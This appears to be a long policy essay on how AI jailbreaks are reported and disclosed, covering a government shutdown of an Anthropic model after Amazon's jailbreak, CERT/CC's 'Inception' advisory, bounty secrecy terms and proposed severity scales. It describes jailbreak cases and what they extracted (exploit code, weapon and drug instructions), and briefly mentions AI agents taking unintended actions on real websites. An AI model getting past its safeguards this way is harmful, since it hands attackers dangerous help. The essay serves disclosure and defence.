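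*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

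Other accounts make this look less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report, and at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, since officials may have asked for general feedback without expecting a jailbreak. But they leave it unclear whether Amazon was helping with a government review or approached the government on its own initiative, at most two days after telling Anthropic.

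In addition to Amazon's report, another researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model may have alarmed officials. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions the claim without naming the researcher, but the description fits Pliny, who had announced a jailbreak on 10 June.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Decoder reports instead that the 90-minute deadline followed the formal order. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either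 model.

Giving a foreigner in the United States access counted as an export, as it had with encryption in the 1990s, and the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had shut everyone out by about 10 p.m.

The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

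### Should Anthropic have withdrawn the model when asked?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. CNAS, the think tank that published Hayum's analysis, also says the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later, so withdrawing the model was almost certainly the only way it could have complied that Friday.

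A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the episode. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. He argues that the government must be able to demand this in an emergency and deserves some deference when it says there is one. A voluntary pause over the weekend would have disrupted users much less than the order did. But a company that withdraws a product after an unexplained phone call makes it easier for officials to demand the same thing next time, even without a good reason.

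Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mainly objects that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, since every company's models have such weaknesses. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

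Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak, but it had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It therefore knew the technical finding, though it may not have known what officials feared. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Good evidence of that would have justified much more urgency than Amazon's findings alone. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

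Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because the company gave Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on the government's approved list of 111. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Still, Amazon's report probably had such a large effect because some officials already wanted to restrict these models.

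The order may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws for models that people use only over the internet. The order might also have conflicted with court decisions that treat published code as speech. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days, so this dispute did less to settle the law than Bernstein's did.

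### What Amazon's researchers found

In its first statement, Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This was a significant omission from the first statement because, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on such code, which security experts call "proofs of concept".

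By then Anthropic had tested whether other models could reproduce these results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The results Amazon's researchers obtained therefore added almost nothing to an attacker's capabilities.

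These tests don't show the most that the technique could have unlocked, because a task every model can do doesn't show what the strongest one would do with a harder target. An administration official told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The official was describing what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was describing what Amazon had got out of it, so both could be right. Their actual disagreement was about whether a trivial gap in the safeguards makes a serious one more likely.

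Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its opinion carries some weight, although Anthropic is the one reporting it.

Anthropic privately sent the report to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. Moussouris runs the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on 14 June, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

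Moussouris said the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. They made an ordinary request for help with it and then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this routine defensive work that had been wrongly called a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair works.

She is right about what defenders need, but that doesn't make the work purely defensive. A script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so an attacker could also use it as a proof of concept. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence that the output was harmless, because it holds whatever the user intends.

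It was still a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the request fell within Anthropic's safety margin and the researchers got an answer anyway. When Moussouris and Zvi deny that there was a jailbreak, they are in effect saying that the safeguards should never have blocked the work, which is a complaint about Anthropic's policy as much as the government's.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It said Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what AI models could generally do by then than of what Amazon found.

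### The fix and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

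The classifier's benefit looks small for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who wanted only those results could probably still get them. The classifier does more good if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8, but defenders also lose the most on those problems when they get the weaker model.

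Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defence. In her 2 July follow-up, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened. She pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use the model with the stricter filter. She also expected other US developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

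### Did secrecy reduce the damage?

Amazon made two private reports, with very different results. The first, to Anthropic, did no harm that anyone has identified. The second went to the government, which could order the model withdrawn but couldn't repair it. Calling both reports "private disclosure" hides this difference.

Secrecy kept the technique from strangers, who would have gained little from it. Most of the damage came from the official response, which secrecy did not prevent. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026) that people normally tell the developer about a flaw and let it release a patch. He also complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government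 had assessed the danger.

Publication might have helped, because other experts could have tried the same request on weaker models within hours. If they had found what Anthropic later found, officials would have had a harder time defending the order. But publication might have alarmed officials even more, and if the jailbreak had been dangerous, attackers could have used it while the experts were still checking. An independent reviewer with confidential access could have made the same comparison without that risk. Moussouris did read the report in confidence, but Anthropic had chosen her and the administration didn't trust her.

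Amazon's report was not civil disobedience. No account suggests that Amazon broke a law. It might have breached Anthropic's usage policy if it lacked permission to test the safeguards, but Sacks described the finder as a trusted partner of both sides. Amazon also made no public appeal. Jassy's concern about the hacking abilities of all leading models was about policy, but he raised it privately with officials, and the company still won't discuss those conversations.

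Amazon told Anthropic first, as in coordinated disclosure, but went to the government at most two days later. That left little time to work out whether weaker models could do the same thing, though the short wait would be reasonable if Amazon believed an attack was close or if officials had asked for the results.

Amazon's responsibility for the shutdown is hard to judge. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, but they thought he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Someone who reports a flaw to an official with the power to ban a product should consider how that official is likely to react. Still, the government chose the remedy, and Amazon had an investment to lose. The only harm to its reputation that Herrera and Nolan mention is that employees joked that the company had "snitched".

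### The shirt

In her June article, Moussouris wrote that she felt like making "'90s-style" T-shirts with the ordinary request from Amazon's report on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back.

The joke depends on a legal difference from the encryption shirts of 1995, which carried the controlled code itself. In 2026 the government controlled access to two models but never restricted the words people might type into them. Anyone could therefore wear Moussouris's shirt through an airport, as a protest that resembles civil disobedience, without breaking a law, a contract or Anthropic's usage policy.

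The shirt is effective but a little unfair to the government. Anyone who reads it will immediately wonder why such an everyday request led to an export ban, but officials were worried about the answer, and an innocent request can produce a dangerous one. To judge whether this answer was dangerous, a reader needs Moussouris's article and Anthropic's tests.

Unlike the shirt, the article was also a disclosure, because it told the public what the researchers had asked the model to do. Anthropic had already described this in general terms on 12 June. Moussouris left out the report, the test code and the details of the manual steps, which makes this a limited disclosure. She did not name Amazon or say whether the researchers had agreed to the disclosure. Both models were offline when she published, and Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, so almost nobody could have tried the request on it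 before the fix. This protected users as an agreed delay normally would, although nobody had agreed to one.

The shirt would not have added to that disclosure, because anyone who read about the shirt in the article had already seen the request. It would have been purely a protest and would have endangered nobody.

Moussouris published under her own name and had something to lose, because she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she called "misguided". Anthropic's part in choosing her is a reason for some caution, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an interview in *The Atlantic* in which she said the company was not paying her.

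A White House official told Axios that Anthropic had "added fuel to the fire" by enlisting an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Masnick (2026), in *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline*, concluded that her involvement was why the models were down. The quotation doesn't support that, because the official placed her involvement after Anthropic's public statement, which came after the order. Her involvement could help explain why the dispute dragged on, but not how it began.

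Moussouris had also used an ordinary channel by signing the open letter to the Commerce Secretary, and she named the policy she wanted changed. After the controls ended, she turned her criticism to the safeguards and asked Anthropic to remove only those most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. Her demand was more precise than anything in Pliny's June post, and she made it without bypassing a safeguard herself.

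## Jailbreaks reported to a coordination centre before publication

Amazon took its finding to the developer and then to a government that could ban the model. Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it to a coordination centre, which passes the report to the right people at each company, keeps a dated record of whom it told, and eventually publishes a notice. The centre cannot repair a model or order anyone to withdraw it.

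The best-known coordination centre is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsors its vulnerability notes. Such a centre is most useful when one flaw affects many companies, because the person who found it would otherwise have to get each company's attention alone.

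### The note of April 2025

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April as note VU#667211, covers two techniques that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. David Kuszmar reported the first, which he named "Inception", and Jacob Liddle reported the second. Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI.

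CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X, which the note lists as the company behind Grok, on 8 April, 17 days before. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft among the replies.

The note includes only one reply, from DeepSeek. The company said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and system prompt in the example and that nothing had leaked. It called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception but also lists it among the affected services. DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, so a customer who saw "not affected" would probably misunderstand the label.

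The note lists the other six companies' status as "unknown" and says that CERT/CC received no statement from them. Yet it also says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Perhaps some companies replied privately, but readers can't tell from the note which services became safer.

The note contains no working prompts, model versions or success rates. It briefly sketches each technique and names the kinds of content an attacker could obtain, such as phishing emails, malware and instructions about drugs or weapons. Cullen, who wrote the note, describes it in the machine-readable version as a "limited advisory" that mainly identifies vendors rather than products. Omitting these details kept a ready-made method from strangers, though an experienced jailbreaker could probably have worked from the sketch. The omissions also meant that outsiders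 could not easily check a company's fix or tell which version of Claude had failed.

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks "low severity on their own" and worried more that the same weakness ran through so many systems.

### The jailbreak that Anthropic marked as resolved

Kuszmar (2026) told his own story in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 14 July 2026. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, he called for companies to slow deployment and be more transparent, and for large-scale research into language model safety. By then he had found seven jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr. The jailbreaks had produced recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine, and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven. Kuszmar reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved".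 The list of outputs covers all the models he tested, so it doesn't show that Claude gave advice on enriching uranium.

A few days before Anthropic went public on about 19 November, at a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says the company did not answer his reports. iGuRu.gr published his complaint on 5 December, and Anthropic had apparently not replied in public by then. The claim that the prompts still worked therefore rests on his own test, which Anthropic could confirm or refute fairly easily.

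He also connects the jailbreak with Claude agents that got into outside systems. He probably means the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. But those happened during the company's own evaluations and internal use, which is a different problem from a stranger typing in an old prompt.

Other finders report similar experiences with Anthropic. ClawdBytes' *Cross model context inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes a researcher who published in May after 94 days. The researcher got no response from Anthropic's dedicated safety address and only two replies overall, both from templates, which treated the findings as feedback rather than as security vulnerabilities. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data*, another researcher wrote several times over 27 days about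 the Claude 4.6 models, got no acknowledgment, and published everything unredacted.

These accounts give only the finders' side. A report may deserve a brief answer, partly because a model can invent the "secret" material that a finder believes he has extracted, as DeepSeek's reply illustrates. Still, "this is feedback" is a poor answer to someone who has found a way past a safeguard. That answer suggests that a jailbreak can go unaddressed when the security team looks for broken software and the safety team doesn't handle reports from outsiders.

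Private reporting sometimes works. In August 2026 Willison described a paper about a flaw that let outsiders read the hidden reasoning of several companies' models. According to the paper, every provider acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working. Part of the flaw lay in the ordinary software around the models, which is usually easier to fix than a model's refusal behaviour.

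### What "fixed" means for a model

A fix for a jailbreak is harder to test than a fix for an ordinary program. When a vendor repairs ordinary software, it releases a new numbered version, and anyone can run the old attack on it to confirm that it fails. A jailbreak's success, however, depends partly on what the attacker asks for. According to the *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), an attack may fail on a request for hate speech but work on other requests. If a company tries a reported prompt on one forbidden subject and gets a refusal, it has learned little about whether the prompt works on others.

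Blocking the prompt may also leave the technique intact. Quanta Magazine reports that companies can patch a jailbreak without retraining the model by filtering out forbidden prompts before the model receives them, but cryptographers have shown how attackers can subvert such filters. Kuszmar thinks even an elementary blocklist would have dealt with Inception. He is right about the exact prompts he used, but a blocklist that catches only those would make his test fail and still leave Claude open to anyone who rewords them.

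Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one refusal doesn't prove that a fix works. Reporting a rate makes more sense, as Anthropic did for the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Even a good rate applies only to the system tested, because a company may later change the filters or release a new model whose safety training handles the old prompt differently.

This could explain Kuszmar's result without anyone having lied to him. Anthropic released several new models in the more than a year and a half between CERT/CC's note and his retest. "Resolved" might have been true of the Claude that people were using when Anthropic closed the report, or it might have meant only that someone had closed the report. Neither explanation is much of an excuse, because a company can save the prompts that people report and try them on every new model before release, which takes little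 work, unlike searching for unknown jailbreaks.

A company can let one old jailbreak return while its defences improve overall. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that the number of working bypasses it had for Claude fell from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive releases. 0DIN pays bounties for jailbreaks, so it knows the market but also profits from interest in it. It counted the 11 on the newest model's first day, so some of the fall may reflect less time for testing. If the trend is real, a finder can be right that Claude is still vulnerable while the company is right that it is much safer.

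A useful claim that a jailbreak is fixed would include the model, the date, the subjects tested and the share of attempts that failed, rather than only the word "resolved".

### Deadlines

In software security, a deadline keeps a vendor from delaying publication forever by promising a fix. The finder reports the flaw, waits a set number of days, and then publishes whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC has long allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day deadline, which it shortens to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. For language models, the *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* describes 30 to 90 days as common. It says that publication venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major society for research on language technology, have required such disclosure since April 2025.

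By these standards, the 50 days that most companies got in 2025 were ordinary and X's 17 were short. When a flaw affects many companies, the centre may reach some of them late, and a single publication date leaves those companies less time. A company that fixes its own model early also has to keep quiet while its competitors fix theirs.

Publicity may make companies fix flaws faster. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes existed for all five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately still had none. This is weak evidence that publication causes fixes, since careful finders often wait until a fix is ready before publishing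 a flaw.

The public can use the news that a safeguard doesn't work and that the company has known for months, so an expired deadline is a good reason to publish that news. It is a much weaker reason to publish the prompt. The usual argument for publishing an unfixed flaw is that users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. This applies less to jailbreaks, because the people at risk are mostly third parties, such as the targets of a phishing campaign, and knowing the prompt doesn't help them. Businesses that build on the model might use the prompt to improve their own filters, but a finder could send it to them privately.

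It is also unclear when the disclosure period should start for a jailbreak that recurs. Anthropic had about 20 months to deal with Inception if the period started in March 2025, which is far longer than any normal deadline. If it started with the retest, Anthropic had perhaps three weeks before the complaint reached the Greek press. The earlier start seems fairer if the prompts really are identical, since Anthropic already had everything it needed. A reworded version should probably get a new deadline.

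### When a failed report leads to protest

If a finder announces that a company has ignored him only because he wants the flaw fixed, the announcement is still part of disclosure, however angry it sounds. It becomes a protest when he asks for the company to change its behaviour. The researcher in ClawdBytes comes close by contrasting Anthropic's silence with its published disclosure policies and child safety commitments, though he leaves readers to draw the conclusion.

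Kuszmar was already campaigning in July, before he retested Inception, so the silence added to his grievances. He jailbreaks models to show that their guardrails are too weak for companies to be releasing them so quickly, whereas Pliny would rather have no guardrails.

| Question | The report, March–April 2025 | The complaint, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break a law or rule? | Testing probably breached some developers' terms; reporting broke no rule | The retest may have breached Anthropic's terms; criticising the company is lawful |
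| Is it public, and is the actor answerable? | Private for up to 50 days, then public with both finders' names | Public, from a finder whom CERT/CC had already named |
| Does it address a stated policy? | No, it asked for a repair | Yes, Anthropic's handling of reports, after a wider call for slower deployment |
| Who else may be harmed? | Few people, since the note gave only a sketch | Possibly some, since attackers learn that an old method works |
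| Does the actor accept the consequences? | Both finders let CERT/CC name them, at little apparent risk | He could lose his account or professional goodwill |
| Did the actor try ordinary channels? | The report was the ordinary channel | Yes, by his account, and Anthropic did not answer |

Like Amazon's, the report was not civil disobedience, because it was lawful and asked for a repair. The complaint is closer, since it is public, principled and aimed at a company's conduct, but it is still ordinary lawful criticism. Kuszmar, like a customer complaining about a car's brakes, therefore doesn't have to show that he had run out of options before saying publicly that a product is faulty.

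Kuszmar's earlier conduct is also some evidence of good faith, because he disclosed his jailbreaks to the companies that could close them. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies close them.

The condition of last resort, or Rawls's weaker condition that normal appeals have failed, matters when a finder wants to go further and release a working prompt. Unanswered emails show only that one channel has failed. A finder can still publish the result without the prompt, let a journalist or an independent laboratory watch the test, or ask CERT/CC to contact the company again and revise its note. The researcher who published without redactions after 27 days had waited less than the shortest common deadline, and at least one of these options was very probably open to him.

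Finders can reply that restraint rewards companies for ignoring them, because a company can safely ignore deadlines if no finder ever publishes the method. This argument is serious when applied to jailbreaks of the kind CERT/CC called low severity, where an attacker gains little and embarrassment may be the only thing that gets a company to act. It doesn't work for a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon, because publication endangers people who had no part in ignoring the report.

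## How disclosure rules would score and route a public jailbreak

The rules for reporting and publishing jailbreaks are still mostly proposals, and their designers usually had security researchers in mind. To see how the proposals would apply to a protester, suppose a network engineer objects to Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter because it keeps blocking her work. She finds a way past it and wants to use the jailbreak to press Anthropic to narrow the filter. She could report the method privately, announce that she has a jailbreak, or post the method for anyone to copy.

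### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated conditions. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what testers may do and how they should report flaws. The technical one would stop the company from suspending their accounts for the same work. Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by suspending an account.

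Longpre and colleagues also described how uncertainty distorts research. Some people study fairly harmless prompts because they don't know how a company would react to dangerous ones, and others share findings only with close contacts. Researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. These observations came from informal discussions among people who wanted the rules changed, so they don't show how common the problems were.

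A technical safe harbour is hard to run, since a researcher's dangerous prompt may look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to authorise, or give suspended users a transparent way to appeal. The engineer would probably struggle to find a sponsor, because few universities would vouch for an outsider campaigning against a safety filter. Pliny, who works under a pseudonym, would find it harder still. An appeal would suit them both better, since they could explain what they had done without anyone's backing.

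The legal safe harbour could cover the engineer if she reported the jailbreak, waited as the policy required, and then published an angry article about the filter, but not if she posted the prompt first. Even if she followed every rule, the company might argue that she had not acted "solely" to test the system, a word that Longpre and colleagues took from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research. A promise based only on what testers do would protect her more reliably, and the company could check her conduct more easily than her reasons.

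### Bounties and secrecy clauses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading companies had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that route was a bounty programme. The company had to accept the finder, who then signed a non-disclosure agreement and submitted work for grading against criteria the finder couldn't see.

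Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy protects the public until a flaw is fixed, but think these clauses do more to protect the companies' reputations. Once a company has fixed a jailbreak, it has no good safety reason to hide that the jailbreak existed, so their criticism is right on that point. Companies have a stronger case for keeping the exact prompt secret, because it may work again on a later model.

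Signing the agreement would be a poor choice for a protester. She might earn a bounty, but she would need the company's permission to tell anyone what she had found, and she couldn't be sure she was allowed to warn other developers whose models had the same weakness. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, Hacker News users complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their work, and that everyone else had no responsible way to report anything.

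Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can tell other affected companies, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. They receive no payment, which removes one doubt about a protester's motives. The engineer could use this programme and still protest, though she would have to wait to publish.

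Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the open one followed the government's action over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports them, but there is also a better reason to be stricter about biological weapons. Many defenders can use the details of a software attack to protect their own systems, while very few people can make good use of instructions for a pathogen. This justifies keeping the instructions secret, but not the company's whole record of failures.

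Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google says fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither with room to explain a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

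They suspect that some companies stay silent because a written record of a risk could later help someone sue them for negligence. They may be right, but a company with an understaffed safety team would also stay silent.

Anthropic may also be relying less on outsiders. It ran bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September 2026 and compared the results with those of an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It wanted the system to match or beat the combined findings of hundreds of bounty participants, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October. Outside finders lose some bargaining power if a company can discover most jailbreaks itself. The public still needs them, because companies have little reason to publicize their own failures.

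Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Companies would publish their grading criteria, and ideally an independent expert would hear appeals. Under these terms, the engineer could eventually publish everything except the prompt and the dangerous answers, which is enough for most protests.

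### Sending one report to several companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built an open-source reporting tool, compared 12 existing reporting systems, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Of the 12 systems, only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

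A finder who uses FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. People who answer yes to the last question get guidance on which authorities to contact, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else fills in a form with as few as six required fields. They can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordination centres, including CERT/CC.

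This would help the engineer if her method worked on several companies' models. She wouldn't have to find each company's form, and no company would hear about the method weeks after its competitors, as X did in 2025. She could also report it without giving her name.

Her complaint about the filter fits less well. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The jailbreak clearly meets this definition. But a filter that blocks legitimate work because Anthropic designed it to be cautious violates no policy, unless she can show that Anthropic also had a policy of letting such work through. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves judgments about how AI should behave. A protester is disputing those judgments, so she would have to make that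 argument somewhere else.

People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a finder has gone public or is about to. Of the systems surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collected this information. A protester who insists on publishing can therefore reduce the danger just by telling the company when she will publish. The company may fix the flaw before the protest, but she can keep her evidence by having a journalist or an independent expert watch the jailbreak work beforehand.

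Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and companies can still ignore the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by setting up an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help finders publish under their own names after a limited delay. Participating companies would fund rewards for finders.

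The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submitted a jailbreak. That would deter some protesters, but it might be a good compromise between full anonymity and a public name. Pliny could keep using his pseudonym in public while the clearinghouse knew who he was, though he might not trust it with that information. Anyone injured by his prompt would have a better chance of finding him.

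### Reporting to the government

CNAS published its plan for government intake on 26 June 2026, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would meet AI developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent process for new jailbreaks, in which officials would reproduce each attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models and share what they learned across the government. Testing other models is especially valuable because the comparison published in June came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

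Officials would judge a jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality is whether it works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many prompts across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
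- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. At the low end, one sophisticated team has it. At the high end, someone has published the technique or the prompt itself.

The government would then match its response to the jailbreak's severity, from patching it to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would protect them from other attackers as well.

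Posting a working prompt would give the engineer's jailbreak the highest score on the diffusion axis, which would make a strong response more likely. If the government cut off access to the model, both she and people who had nothing to do with her protest would lose it. Pliny cited this kind of reaction as his reason for withholding his method in July. An official process might make such overreactions rarer, because officials would have to establish what the jailbreak unlocked before choosing a remedy.

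Under the plan, officials would also "authorize public disclosure in a manner that minimizes security risk". If that covers only what the government releases, it is unobjectionable. If it means that finders need permission to publish, it resembles the licensing system that Bernstein challenged in the 1990s, and someone who wanted to criticise the government's policy on AI models would have to ask the government first. CNAS sets no deadline for the decision and provides no appeal. Judge Fletcher objected to the encryption rules partly because they lacked firm time limits and court review.

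### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. It wanted companies and governments to describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale applies only to cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors give a jailbreak four scores:

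- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert can tell which.
- Breadth measures how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
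- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Assessors assume that the attacker already has the technique.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public technique receives the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

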